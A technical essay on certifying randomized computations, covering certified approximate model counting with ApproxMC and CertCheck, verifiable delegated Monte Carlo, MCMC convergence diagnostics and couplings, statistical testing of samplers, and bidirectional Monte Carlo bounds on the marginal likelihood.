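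Adding a constraint can never add solutions, so the second and third conditions together show that m is the smallest value that works. The certificate therefore doesn't need to record how ApproxMC found m, which involves trying many values and reusing earlier results to save time. The proof that no further solutions exist takes the most computation, but it is needed only once per round, which means nine proofs for δ = 0.2, regardless of the number of variables.

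Tan and colleagues illustrate this with a formula about two pigeons and five holes. Each of its ten variables says whether a particular pigeon occupies a particular hole. Each pigeon must occupy at least one hole and may occupy several, but no hole can contain both. Every hole is therefore empty, occupied by the first pigeon, or occupied by the second, which gives 3⁵ = 243 arrangements. At least one pigeon has no hole in 63 of these, which leaves 180 solutions.

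Since 180 is above the threshold of 73, the counter has to add constraints. One constraint leaves 90 solutions on average, and two leave 45. In the example's first round, the counter listed 51 survivors, and the external proof had to show that there was no 52nd. The certified count after nine rounds was 184. A round returns this count if, for instance, 46 solutions survive two constraints. With ε = 0.8, the guarantee allows any count from 180/1.8 = 100 to 180 × 1.8 = 324. A recipient who sees only the 184 can conclude that the true count lies between 103 and 331, unless the random draw was unlucky.

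### Cost

Tan and colleagues tested the tools on 1,896 counting problems with ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. Each program had 5,000 seconds and 16 gigabytes of memory per problem. ApproxMC solved 1,211 problems and ApproxMCCert produced certificates for 1,202, so recording the run adds very little overhead. CertCheck fully verified 1,018 of the certificates, or 84.7%. It ran out of memory on 138 and out of time on 46. Where it succeeded, it took 4.6 times as long as the counter on average.

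This is a good result, because most checkers get more generous limits than the solvers they check. The rounds are also independent, so several machines could check them at the same time. But checking also involves a lot of solving, because the certificate doesn't contain the proofs that no further solutions exist. CertCheck calls an untrusted solver, CryptoMiniSat, to find each proof and a formally verified program to confirm it.

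The proofs need special treatment because of the parity constraints. Expressing a parity constraint on k variables takes 2ᵏ⁻¹ ordinary clauses, unless one adds auxiliary variables. Tan and colleagues designed a proof format in which adding two parity constraints together is a single step. The new proofs were 30 times smaller on average than those from an earlier method, and over 8,000 times smaller in one case. CertCheck could verify only 527, 563 and 623 of the 1,202 certificates with proofs from the three older methods.

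The certified version of ApproxMC is slower than the fastest uncertified one because the certificates do not yet cover two newer techniques, a preprocessing step that finds a smaller set of variables for the constraints and an improved rounding rule. Together, these techniques raise the number of problems that ApproxMC solves from 1,211 to 1,787.

### Bugs

The project turned up errors in the solver, in the counter and in the published mathematics:

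- CryptoMiniSat had a bug in the way it handled parity constraints. Its developers test the solver with large numbers of random formulas, but the code had become so complex that these tests could not have found the bug.
- ApproxMC drew slightly biased random bits, and certain seeds could send it into an infinite loop.
- The published analysis of ApproxMC omitted a condition. One of the four bounds behind the 0.36 holds only if ε is at most 1.

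The developers hadn't known about any of these errors, and no user had reported them. They have since fixed the software. The missing condition doesn't affect the default setting, but without it Tan and colleagues could prove only a weaker bound for that event, which raises the total from 0.36 to about 0.44. Five failures in nine rounds could then have a probability of up to 0.35, well above the promised 0.2.

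The trusted source of random bits matters because a checker that took its bits from the counter could have confirmed every later step of the run and still missed that the bits were biased.

### What an accepted count guarantees

The theorem behind CertCheck covers any counter, including a malicious one that knows the random bits in advance. For a fixed formula and randomly drawn bits, CertCheck accepts a count outside the allowed range with probability at most δ. The three conditions leave only one possible result for each round, so a dishonest counter can make the check fail but can't get a different number accepted. An accepted count is therefore outside the range only if the random bits themselves lead to such a count. By the same theorem, if the counter produces a valid certificate for every possible string of random bits, CertCheck returns a count within the range with probability at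 least 1 − δ.

The theorem bounds the probability that CertCheck accepts a wrong count, not the probability that an accepted count is wrong. Suppose a fifth of all seeds lead to a wrong count that CertCheck accepts, the most that δ = 0.2 allows, and the counter crashes on all the others. CertCheck then accepts a count only 20% of the time, but every count it accepts is wrong. A user who tried a new seed after each crash would be certain to get a wrong count eventually. Someone who allows up to k seeds should therefore assume a failure probability of up to kδ and choose δ accordingly.

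A counter that picks its own seed can exploit the same loophole. It tries seeds (five on average in this case) until a run goes wrong, then submits a genuine record of that run.

Choosing the constraints directly is even easier. A constraint that contains no variables and requires an even number of ones removes no solutions, but it raises m by one, which doubles the estimate. With two of these at the start of every round, the estimate for the pigeons would typically be around 45 × 2⁴ = 720, even though every list of solutions would be correct and every proof would pass. A randomly drawn constraint has a 1 in 2,048 chance of being of this kind.

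The formula must also be fixed before anyone draws the random bits, because someone who knew the bits could write a formula for which they give an inaccurate result. Nine rounds need a manageable number of bits, 891 for the pigeon example and about 9 million (roughly a megabyte) for 1,000 variables.

Apart from the random bits, the trusted base includes Isabelle's logical core, Isabelle's translation of the verified checker into an executable program, and the unverified code that reads files and connects CertCheck to the external proof checker.

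The guarantee applies to a single count, but a conditional probability needs two. The default settings then allow an error factor of 1.8², or 3.24, and the chance that at least one count falls outside its error bound could be as high as 0.4. Safety-critical uses would need much smaller values of both ε and δ.

### Counting the inputs that fool a network

*Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) extended these tools to neural networks in which every neuron outputs a single bit. A typical question is how many of the inputs that differ from a given input in at most a few bits change the network's output. This count is more informative than whether such an input exists, because one almost always does. Dividing the count by the number of all inputs in the neighbourhood gives the probability that a random small change alters the output.

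A neuron in such a network outputs 1 exactly when at least k of its inputs have the required values. Translating a network with a few hundred neurons into clauses can produce a formula with millions of variables and clauses. Yang and colleagues let the solver, the counter and the checker work with the neurons' rules directly. The proof of ApproxMC's guarantee still held, because it applies to any type of formula to which one can add parity constraints.

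With the same ε, δ and limits as before, Yang and colleagues obtained fully certified answers to 86% of the counting questions, compared with 4% for the method based on clauses. They report a 218-fold speedup over that method. Certification again exposed a bug. When the solver reversed the signs in a neuron's rule, it failed to update its record of which values to watch, and so drew false conclusions.

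Fichte and Szeider's 2026 comparison of tools for certified counting includes ApproxMCCert alongside the checkers for exact counts. The approach has not spread to randomized algorithms in general. *AL5*, an undated description of a dissertation project at RWTH Aachen, calls formally verified checkers for certifying randomized algorithms an open problem. CertCheck solves this problem for one algorithm, but according to the project description, other prominent algorithms, such as Karger's method for finding a minimum cut in a graph, have no known certifying version.

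### Checking an average that others computed

CertCheck works step by step, which suits a search for solutions. Many other estimates average a huge number of samples, and recomputing every sample to check them would save no work. *Trustworthy Monte Carlo* (Harviainen, Kaski and Koivisto, 2022) describes a way to check such an average with far less work than computing it takes.

In their setting, a verifier hands the calculation to a prover, which may be a network of thousands of volunteers' computers. Some computers may be faulty, and some volunteers may send back made-up numbers. As with CertCheck, the randomness can't come from the prover, so the verifier supplies the random bits, and the average then has a single correct value.

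The check works because two different polynomials of degree D agree at most at D points. Suppose the correct values at 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 5 and 10, which lie on the curve x² + 1, but the prover returns 2, 5 and 11. The quadratic through the returned values differs from x² + 1 everywhere except at 1 and 2. If all arithmetic is modulo 101, comparing the two polynomials at a random point exposes the error in 99 of 101 cases. With a larger modulus, the chance of missing the error becomes negligible.

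Now suppose the average involves a million samples:

1. Divide the samples into 1,000 groups of 1,000. There is a polynomial p whose value at k is the sum of group k, for every k from 1 to 1,000.
2. The prover evaluates p at enough points to determine it. The number required is about 1,000 times the degree of the calculation behind each sample.
3. The verifier reconstructs a polynomial from the returned values and compares it at one random point with the true p, which the verifier evaluates directly.
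4. If they agree, the verifier adds up the 1,000 group sums and divides by a million.

Evaluating p at one point takes about as much work as computing one group, and would almost certainly reveal an error in any group. The verifier's work therefore grows roughly with the square root of the prover's. If the prover sends twice as many values as necessary, the verifier can recover the correct polynomial even if up to a quarter of them are wrong.

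A million independent samples need at least a million random bits, and generating them would cancel the time saved. Harviainen and colleagues avoid this by using bits that are only pairwise independent. Twenty coin tosses give 1,048,575 such bits, one for each nonempty set of tosses, where the bit records whether the set contains an odd number of heads. Pairwise independence is enough for Chebyshev's inequality, as it was for the parity constraints in WISH.

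The number of samples depends on the ratio of the average of W² to the square of the average of W, where W is the value of one sample. The user must know an upper limit for this ratio. For an event of probability p, the ratio is 1/p, so rare events require many samples, as in plain simulation. If p is one in a million, Chebyshev's inequality requires about 400 million samples to get within 10% with probability 3/4. The square root of that number, 20,000, gives a rough idea of how much the verifier could save.

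### Where the savings disappear

The method works only if the samples can be computed with additions and multiplications, and it is efficient only if the calculation's degree stays low. Harviainen and colleagues show that this is possible for several known estimators. One estimates the permanent of a matrix, a sum over all ways of picking one entry from each row and column. For a 40 × 40 matrix of zeros and ones, the main factor in the prover's work is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, and the main factor in the verifier's work is the square root of that, about 58. Neither figure includes the work of computing a determinant for each sample, the effect of the required accuracy, or other smaller factors.

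Counting the solutions of a formula made of m alternatives, each a list of conditions on some of n variables, is a less favourable case. A classic sampling algorithm already does this quickly, and rewriting it as a polynomial increases the total work by a factor of about mn². For m = n = 100, the published formulas, without constants and logarithms, give 10⁸ steps for the original algorithm to estimate the count to within 10%, compared with 10¹⁴ for the prover and about 10⁷ for the verifier. Delegating the computation would rarely make sense here, because the verifier would still do about a tenth of the original work while the prover did a million times more.

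Another example is the gradient used to fit a Bayesian logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. It requires a logarithm and an exponential, which are not polynomials, so Harviainen and colleagues approximate them with piecewise cubic polynomials. Choosing the right piece requires comparing numbers bit by bit, which makes the calculation larger at every stage.

They report no large experiments, only a small proof-of-concept implementation of one of the permanent estimators, so whether the method is practical could still depend on the constants and logarithmic factors that the theory omits. They also leave open whether it extends to Markov chain Monte Carlo. One obstacle is that each state of the chain depends on the previous one, so if a single step is a polynomial of degree 2, the state after 100 steps can have degree 2¹⁰⁰, far too high for a prover to evaluate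 at enough points.

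## Samples from a Markov chain: what can be certified

A count can be checked against its true value, but a sample is correct only in the sense that it came from the right distribution. Suppose a program samples from the posterior of the sprinkler network, given wet grass, and returns "rain, sprinkler on". This configuration has a posterior probability of 0.004, so a correct sampler returns it about once in 226 runs, while a broken one might return it every time. The output looks the same in both cases, and a certificate attached to it could prove only that the configuration is possible.

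The usual measure of a sampler's error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that its distribution and the target distribution give to the same event. For distributions P and Q over a finite set, it equals ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|. A sampler that always returns "no rain, sprinkler on" never produces an impossible configuration, but its distance from the posterior is 0.358, because it gives rain a probability of 0 instead of 0.358. If the distance is proven to be at most 0.01, no event's probability is off by more than 0.01. Because this bound is absolute, it is of little use for estimating the probability of dangers rarer than 1 in 100.

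### Diagnostics on a distribution with two peaks

In Markov chain Monte Carlo, the distribution after t steps approaches the target as t grows, and users have to decide when to stop. Most users run several chains and compute convergence diagnostics. The diagnostic R-hat compares the variation between the chains with the variation within each, and is close to 1 when the chains agree. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would estimate an average as precisely as the chain's correlated states do.

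*MCMC Can See Can't See* (Matsui Smola, 2026) tested R-hat and effective sample size on a target with two well-separated bell curves of equal weight. Four chains started in the same peak and were still there after 20,000 steps. Over 30 repetitions, R-hat never exceeded 1.0023 and the effective sample size never fell below 4,858. These results easily pass a common rule that accepts an R-hat below 1.01 and requires an effective sample size of 200. But the chains' distance from the target was about 1/2, because they gave the other peak a probability of about 0.

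The effective sample size is especially misleading here. It is in the thousands, but the chains' estimate for the probability of the missing peak is 0, which gives a squared error of 1/4. A single independent draw from the target would give an estimate of either 0 or 1, with the same squared error.

More diagnostics help, but Matsui Smola proves that no finite list can certify convergence. Suppose the target gives the values −1, 0 and 1 a probability of 1/3 each, and a chain jumps freely between −1 and 1 but reaches 0 only about once in three million steps. If the chain starts at −1 or 1 with equal probability, its mean is exactly right at every step, but after 20,000 steps the probability that it is at 0 is still below 0.01. Monitoring the variance as well would reveal the problem, but with four values an error could be hidden from both diagnostics. In general, m diagnostics and the requirement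 that probabilities add up to 1 impose m + 1 conditions. If we divide the space into m + 2 regions, we can always move probability between them while satisfying all the conditions.

The theorem holds even if the user knows the exact value of every monitored average, which nobody does in practice. It concerns exact convergence, but it still matters to users who can tolerate a small error. The chain in the proof can be made as slow as we like, so a sizeable error can stay hidden for any number of steps.

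### The complexity of judging convergence

A better diagnostic might analyse the chain's code as well as its output. Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010), in *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*, studied how well any such method could work. They made the task easier by giving the diagnostic the rule by which the chain moves, its starting state, and a correct upper bound t_max on its mixing time, the number of steps after which the starting state has little influence. The diagnostic also has to distinguish only two clearly different cases. For example, it might have to accept if the chain's distribution is less than 1/8 from its limit after t steps, and reject if it is still more than 3/8 away after 2t steps. Otherwise, it may give either answer.

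Even this is hard if t_max is more than about 28 times t. A fast diagnostic would also solve every problem in the class SZK (statistical zero knowledge), which most complexity theorists consider impossible. If the chain has to converge from every starting state, the task is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as proving that a formula has no solution. If no limit on the mixing time is given, the task is PSPACE-complete, which is believed to be harder.

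These results concern the worst case, so diagnostics may still work on particular kinds of chains. Users can also run the chain for 10 · t_max steps, after which the distance is at most 4⁻¹⁰, or about one in a million. It is hard to tell whether they could have safely stopped much earlier. However, a useful t_max is seldom available. Bhatnagar and colleagues note that for a chain with 2¹⁰⁰ states, users may not know whether it needs a thousand steps or 2⁵⁰.

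The hardness results don't rule out certificates either. For a given starting state, a prover with unlimited computing power could convince a randomized checker that the chain has converged after t steps, or that it hasn't. To test a claim that it hasn't, the checker secretly tosses a coin and sends either the state after t steps or the state after a run long enough to have converged, and the prover guesses which it was. If the two distributions are a distance d apart, the best possible guess is right with probability ½ + d/2, which is 69% for a distance of 3/8 and 56% for 1/8, so a few hundred rounds distinguish the two cases. To prove that the chain has converged, the prover shows that the two distributions overlap enough, and the checker tests this claim with random hash functions, much as approximate counters do.

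A prover can demonstrate that a Markov chain fails to converge from some starting state. But short proofs that a chain converges from every starting state probably don't exist in general, because the same method would give short proofs that formulas have no solutions. Nobody knows how to carry out the prover's role efficiently.

### Coupling from the past

Coupling from the past, the algorithm in Propp and Wilson's *Exact sampling with coupled Markov chains and applications to statistical mechanics* (1996), uses a Markov chain but returns samples from exactly the target distribution, so the user does not have to decide when to stop the chain.

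Suppose a chain has states 1, 2 and 3, and we toss a fair coin at each step. Heads moves the chain up by one, or leaves it at 3 if it is already there. Tails moves it down by one, or leaves it at 1 if it is already there. In the long run, the chain spends a third of its time in each state.

Suppose three copies of the chain, one starting in each state, all use the same coin tosses. Once two copies meet, they stay together, and once all three have met, the starting state no longer matters. Returning the state where all three first meet still gives the wrong distribution. All three meet only after two equal tosses in a row, at 3 after two heads and at 1 after two tails, so this method never returns 2. Its output distribution is at distance 1/3 from the target.

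Coupling from the past fixes the time at which we read off the answer, time 0, and moves the start back instead:

1. Toss a coin for the step from time −1 to time 0, and apply it to all three states.
2. If the copies haven't met by time 0, start one step earlier. Toss a new coin for the added step and keep the old tosses for the later ones.
3. Repeat until all copies are in the same state at time 0, and return that state.

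Suppose the first toss is tails and the next two are heads:

| Start | Tosses in order of time | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | tails | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| −2 | heads, tails | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| −3 | heads, heads, tails | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The copies meet in state 3 at time −1, but the algorithm still applies the last toss and returns 2. Over all possible tosses, it returns 2 with probability 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3, and the same series gives the probabilities of 1 and 3.

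This works in general because a copy of the chain that had been running forever would have exactly the target distribution at time 0. Wherever that copy was at time −3, the last three tosses would have brought it to state 2, so the algorithm has returned the copy's state. The algorithm must keep the old tosses after each failure. If it tossed new coins for every step instead, it would return 2 only about 16% of the time.

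Abandoning slow runs also causes errors. A user who gives up whenever the copies need more than two tosses will see only 1 and 3. The running time is random, so a run may miss a user's deadline, but the user can't discard it without introducing this error.

Large problems have too many starting states to follow, but in the example, following the lowest and the highest was enough. Every toss keeps the copies in order, so when the copies from 1 and 3 have met, the copy from 2 must have met them too. The same shortcut works for Ising models in which neighbouring particles tend to align. One copy starts with all particles up and another with all particles down, and the copies from every other starting state stay between them. Novotny, in *Introduction to the Propp-Wilson Method of Exact Sampling for the Ising Model*, uses this to draw exact samples, with or without random magnetic fields, and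 measures how the time until the copies meet depends on temperature and system size.

If some pairs are more likely to differ than to agree, the order breaks down, as in the triangle where this is true of all three pairs. The tables of a general Bayesian network need not respect this kind of order either. The method is therefore practical for some models in physics and image processing and for certain Bayesian posteriors, but it does not replace ordinary chains.

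Where it does work, anyone given the coin tosses can check a run by starting the highest and lowest copies at the recorded time and confirming that both reach the returned state. The tosses must come from a source the sender can't influence, as with approximate counts.

### Two chains with a lag

*Estimating Convergence of Markov chains with L-Lag Couplings* (Biswas, Jacob and Vanetti, 2019) uses meeting times to estimate an upper bound on the distance between the chain's distribution and its target after any given number of steps. The method works with many common samplers.

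The method runs two chains, X and Y, with the same starting distribution. X takes L steps alone, then both chains step at the same time, so X stays L steps ahead. Each chain by itself follows the ordinary rules, but their random choices are linked to make them meet and then stay together. For example, if each chain proposes its next position from a bell curve around its current one, the method makes both propose the same point as often as the overlap of the two curves allows.

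Let τ be the number of steps that X has taken when they meet, πₜ the chain's distribution after t steps, and π the target. Then

d_TV(πₜ, π) ≤ E[max(0, ⌈(τ − L − t)/L⌉)],

where E is the average over all possible runs and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The bound follows from comparing the distributions after t, t + L, t + 2L steps, and so on. The distance between two neighbours in this sequence is at most the probability that the chains haven't met by then. Adding up all these distances gives a bound on the distance between πₜ and the limit.

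Suppose L is 100 and three runs give meeting times of 180, 250 and 420. For t = 50, the expression inside the average is 1, 1 and 3, so the estimate is 5/3, which is useless because a total variation distance never exceeds 1. For t = 200, the values are 0, 0 and 2, and the estimate is 2/3. From t = 320 onwards, the estimate is 0. Three runs are far too few, but with any number of runs the estimated bound falls to 0 once t reaches the longest observed meeting time minus L, whatever the true distance.

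Biswas and colleagues first tested the method on a bell curve centered at 0, with chains that started at 10. Using 10,000 pairs of chains and a lag of 150, they obtained bounds close to the exact distances. A lag of 1 gave looser bounds. They also compared two samplers on an Ising model with 32 × 32 particles. For Gibbs sampling, they used 500 pairs and a lag of a million steps, and the bound stayed on a plateau for much of the first million steps. Parallel tempering runs several chains at different interaction strengths and lets them swap states. Its bound fell much faster, and a lag of 20,000 was enough.

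A target with two peaks, at −4 and 4, shows how the estimate can mislead. The chains started near 10, on the side of the right-hand peak. With a lag of 1, the two chains met quickly near that peak in all of the first 1,000 runs, so the estimated bound soon became low even though the chains had hardly ever visited the left-hand peak. With 5,000 or 10,000 runs, one chain in a few pairs crossed to the other peak before the two met, and the long meeting times of these pairs raised the estimate considerably.

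The inequality is correct in this example, but rare events dominate its right-hand side. Suppose that one pair in 3,000 is separated and takes 10,000 steps to meet. For t = 500 and a lag of 1, such pairs add about 3 to the average, so the true bound is valid but useless. Yet a user who runs 1,000 pairs has a 72% chance of seeing no such pair.

A lag of 18,000 solved the problem, and 1,000 and 10,000 runs gave almost the same estimates. The first chain had often crossed to the other peak by the time the second started, so separated pairs were common. However, choosing such a long lag requires some idea of how slowly the chains move between peaks. The theorem also assumes that the probability of a long meeting time falls exponentially with its length, but the constants are unknown. Without them, a finite number of runs can't give a guaranteed confidence limit for the average, so the result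 is an estimate of a bound rather than a certificate.

### Error bounds from 2026

Matsui Smola also bounds the maximum mean discrepancy, the largest difference between the chain's averages and the target's over a chosen class of functions. The bound holds at all inspection times simultaneously, so a user may stop as soon as it is small enough. It has the form √(M² + U²), where M covers the monitored part of the error and U covers the rest. If M is 0.03 and U is 0.04, the discrepancy is at most 0.05.

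U and M both require information that users of Markov chains usually lack. U requires a known limit on how far the starting distribution was from the target. M requires reference values for the target's averages with a known error, which a chain that has merely passed its diagnostics can't supply. In the experiments on five regression problems, these values came from independent draws from the target. Such draws also give a direct bound that needs no assumption about the starting distribution and was nearly as tight at the last inspection. So far, the method seems more useful for studying samplers on problems with known answers than for certifying answers to new problems.

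*Pathwise stability of Wasserstein contractive Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2026) concerns chains in which two copies with different starting points move closer together on average. Under further conditions, the average over the first n steps of almost every run differs from the true value by at most C · log n/√n, which is about 0.014 · C for a million steps. But C can differ from run to run, and the theorem proves only that it is finite, so the theorem alone doesn't give a numerical error bound for a particular run.

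### Testing a sampler on pairs of solutions

An alternative to certifying samples is to examine the sampler, either through the marginal likelihood estimates it yields or by testing its output directly. Plain testing is slow when there are many possible outputs. Suppose a formula has N solutions and a sampler returns only half of them, each equally often. Its output looks like a perfect sampler's until a solution repeats, which takes about √N samples, or 35 trillion for 2⁹⁰ solutions.

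Chakraborty and Meel (2019), in *On Testing of Uniform Samplers*, made the number of samples independent of N. Their tester, Barbarik, checks whether a sampler returns all solutions of a formula with about equal probability. It repeats these steps:

1. Draw one solution from the sampler under test and another from a trusted uniform sampler.
2. Construct a new formula whose solutions all agree with one of these two on the original variables, with equally many for each.
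3. Run the sampler on the new formula many times. If one of the two solutions comes up much more often than the other, reject the sampler.

Suppose a sampler gives half of the solutions a probability of 1.9/N each and the other half 0.1/N each. In almost half of all rounds, the first solution comes from the more probable half and the second from the other. The sampler should then return the first solution 95% of the time, which is easy to distinguish from 50%.

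Barbarik has two thresholds. It accepts with probability at least 1 − δ if the probability of every solution is within a fraction ε of 1/N. It rejects with probability at least 1 − δ if the absolute errors in the probabilities add up to at least η, which means a total variation distance of at least η/2. Between the thresholds, it may do either. The number of samples grows roughly as 1/(η − ε)⁴, so halving the gap between the thresholds requires about 16 times as many samples.

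The experiments used 101 formulas with up to 2⁹⁰ solutions, with ε = 0.6, η = 0.9 and δ = 0.1. Accepting a sampler on one formula took 1,729,750 samples. UniGen2, which has a proven guarantee of near-uniformity, passed on all 101 formulas. QuickSampler and SearchTreeSampler, which have no such guarantee, failed on every formula after about 250 samples. In an earlier comparison, standard statistical tests had not distinguished the three samplers.

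The rejections are more informative than the acceptances. With these settings, Barbarik is guaranteed to reject a sampler only if its distance from uniform is at least 0.45. A sampler that omitted 40% of the solutions and returned the rest with equal probability would have a distance of 0.4, so it might pass.

The guarantee that Barbarik rejects bad samplers also assumes that the sampler favours one solution over the other on the new formula just as it did on the original. A sampler that recognized test formulas could behave well on those alone. Barbarik randomizes the construction of these formulas to make them harder to recognize, and Chakraborty and Meel regard their results as evidence that the assumption holds for the samplers they tested. An acceptance, which they call a "certificate of uniformity", is only the result of a statistical test of one sampler on one formula.

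Another reason for caution is that, once Barbarik existed, developers could tune samplers until they passed. Soos, Golia and colleagues (2022) report in *On Quantitative Testing of Samplers* that Barbarik accepted CMSGen, a sampler without any theoretical analysis, on every formula. They then built ScalBarbarik, which uses computationally harder test formulas and gives a graded result. ScalBarbarik did not accept CMSGen as uniform.

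Posteriors are rarely uniform, so testing a posterior sampler requires a tester that handles weighted distributions. *On Testing of Samplers* (2020) introduced one, Barbarik2. Barbarik2 needed too many samples for large problems, and *On Scalable Testing of Samplers* (2023) reports an exponential reduction in that number.

Bhattacharyya, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Instance Dependent Testing of Samplers using Interval Conditioning*, extended testing to distributions over infinitely many whole numbers. Their tester, Lachesis, changes the sampler's code so that it returns only values from a chosen interval. To estimate the probability of a value x, it starts with a wide interval around x, draws a sample, shrinks the interval until the sample lies on its edge, and repeats this until only x is left. The rarer x is, the more rounds this takes. A probability of one in a thousand takes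 about seven on average, because ln 1,000 is 6.9. (Lachesis adds a small random offset to each whole number, since the method works only for continuous distributions.)

On binomial samplers, Lachesis was on average over 1,000 times faster than CubeProbe, an earlier tester. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also introduced errors into the constants of NumPy-style binomial and Poisson samplers. Lachesis caught the errors for almost all parameter settings, and it accepted two altered Poisson samplers whose changes don't affect the distribution. Some decisions took about 40,000 calls to the sampler and others nearly 10 million. The guarantee of rejection is again coarse, because it applies only to samplers at a distance of at least 0.5.

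### Samplers with a proof

For a simple sampler, a proof can give far more assurance than a test. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show a two-line program for the geometric distribution, which describes the number of attempts needed to succeed when each attempt has probability p of success. The program draws a uniform random number U between 0 and 1 and returns log(1 − U)/log(1 − p), rounded up. The result is at most k exactly when U ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Since U is uniform, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the correct value for every k.

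The proof also shows that the program can return 0 attempts, an impossible result, because typical random number generators can return exactly 0. With a standard generator, the chance of this is about one in 9 × 10¹⁵, so no practical test would find the flaw.

A proof that code follows the rules of a Markov chain is less useful, because a correctly implemented chain can still be stuck on one peak. The compiled graphs used for exact counting avoid this problem because they can produce exact samples from the posterior. In the graph for wet grass, the top node has the value 0.448, the sum of 0.160 for rain and 0.288 for no rain. To draw a sample, we choose rain with probability 0.160/0.448 ≈ 0.358, then move down the graph, choosing a case at each "or" node in proportion to its value. We then draw any variable that doesn't appear in the chosen branch from its own probabilities.

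KUS, which Chakraborty and Meel mention as a possible trusted sampler for Barbarik, draws uniform samples from a graph built by knowledge compilation. If a checker has accepted the certificate for the graph, we only need to verify the short program that computes the values and walks down the graph, and to trust the random bits and the encoding. But this works only if the graph is small enough to build, and people mostly turn to Markov chains when it isn't.

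## Upper and lower bounds on the marginal likelihood

Many samplers also estimate the marginal likelihood of the data, which statisticians use to compare probabilistic models. A model that makes the observed data more probable has more evidence in its favour. The estimate also helps to judge the quality of the samples, but only if we know how far it is from the true value. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015) mention in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* that seemingly very different algorithms can report nearly the same value with high confidence and still be far from the truth. Their method, bidirectional Monte Carlo, gives a lower and an upper bound on the true value.

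### An estimate that is rarely much too high

In the sprinkler network with the sprinkler summed out, rain is the only unknown. It rains with probability 0.2, and the likelihood of wet grass is 0.802 with rain and 0.36 without. The marginal likelihood Z is 0.2 × 0.802 + 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.448. To estimate Z by simulation, we can draw "rain" or "no rain" from the prior (the distribution before we observe the grass) and record the likelihood. We record 0.802 with probability 0.2 and 0.36 with probability 0.8, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals Z on average.

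An unbiased estimate that is never negative can't often be much too high. If it exceeded 100Z in more than 1% of runs, those runs alone would bring the average above Z. In general, Markov's inequality gives

Pr(ln Ẑ > ln Z + b) ≤ e⁻ᵇ,

where Ẑ is the estimate. Differences between natural logarithms are measured in nats, and one nat is a factor of about 2.72. The chance of overshooting by 10 nats is at most 1 in 22,000. Dividing a single estimate by 100 therefore gives a lower bound on Z that holds with 99% confidence, on real as well as simulated data.

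The estimate can still be far too low. An estimator that returns a million times Z in one run out of a million, and 0 in all the others, is also right on average. An estimator that draws from the prior behaves much like this in large problems, because randomly drawn parameters hardly ever fit the data.

Annealed importance sampling replaces the leap from prior to posterior with many small steps. It uses intermediate distributions proportional to the prior times the likelihood raised to a power β, which rises from 0 to 1. With k equal steps, it works as follows:

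1. Draw a state from the prior and set w = 1.
2. Multiply w by the likelihood of the current state raised to the power 1/k.
3. Move the state with a Markov chain step designed for the next intermediate distribution.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until β reaches 1. The final state is an approximate posterior sample, and w is an unbiased estimate of Z.

### Running the sampler backwards

An upper bound is harder to get, because it requires showing that no further weight lies elsewhere. Grosse and colleagues obtain one by starting from an exact posterior sample and taking the same steps in reverse order. The key is an identity that holds for every path of states:

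w = Z × (probability of the path backwards) / (probability of the path forwards).

The fraction averages 1 over forward runs because the backward probabilities of all paths add up to 1, so w is an unbiased estimate of Z. The inverted fraction averages 1 over backward runs for the same reason, so 1/w is an unbiased estimate of 1/Z. By Markov's inequality, w is below Z/100 in at most 1% of backward runs, so 100w is an upper bound on Z with 99% confidence.

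Users normally lack an exact posterior sample, but every simulated dataset comes with one. Suppose we draw the weather from the prior and then draw the state of the grass given that weather. Among the simulations with wet grass, it rained in 35.8%, which is the posterior probability of rain. The weather that produced the simulated grass is therefore an exact posterior sample.

In the sprinkler example with a single step, ln w averages −0.861 over forward runs and −0.735 over backward runs. These correspond to marginal likelihoods of 0.423 and 0.479, on either side of the exact value, 0.448. The two values get closer with more steps, and in theory they meet if the computation is long enough.

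Grosse and colleagues used the method to find out which estimators work. They simulated datasets of 50 points with 25 dimensions from three probabilistic models, and ran both directions until the bounds agreed to within one nat. Fitting a wrong model to these data lowered the log marginal likelihood by between 6 and 69 nats, so they set a target of 10 nats for the typical error. On a clustering model, only three of the practical methods met it: sequential Monte Carlo in 10 seconds, annealed importance sampling in 38 and nested sampling in 51. On a model that approximates a matrix by one of low rank, only annealed importance sampling met it. The Bayesian information criterion, a popular shortcut, was by far the least accurate method on the clustering model, worse even than drawing parameters at random from the prior.

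### What the gap reveals about the samples

The gap between the bounds also limits the error of the samples. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(q‖p) is the average of ln(q(x)/p(x)) over draws x from q, and it is 0 only if the two distributions are equal. Write F and B for the distributions of whole paths in forward and backward runs. Taking logarithms in the identity for w gives

- average of ln w over forward runs = ln Z − D(F‖B)
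- average of ln w over backward runs = ln Z + D(B‖F)

The average gap is therefore D(F‖B) + D(B‖F). Ignoring all states of a path except the final one can't increase a divergence, so the gap is at least D(q‖p) + D(p‖q), where q is the distribution of the sampler's output and p is the posterior. This sum is the Jeffreys divergence J, which is larger when the sampler misses probable regions or visits improbable ones. By a standard inequality, the total variation distance between q and p is at most √J/2.

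For a sampler that draws rain from its prior, the gap is 0.126 nats. This means the total variation distance is at most 0.178, and the actual distance is 0.158. A gap of one nat, which is excellent for estimating Z, would only mean that the distance is at most 0.5.

Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016), in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*, derived this two-sided bound and tested how tight it is. They used 7 × 7 grids, which are small enough for exact calculation. With 1,000 intermediate distributions, the values in nats were:

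| Target distribution | True Jeffreys divergence | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| random, fairly even weights | 0.005 | 0.071 |
| random, very uneven weights | 1.84 | 2.31 |
| four regions behind a barrier | 1.09 | 1.18 |

The bound is loose for the good sampler and fairly tight for the bad ones. In the sprinkler example, k steps with perfect moves would make the final samples exact, but the gap would still be 0.126/k.

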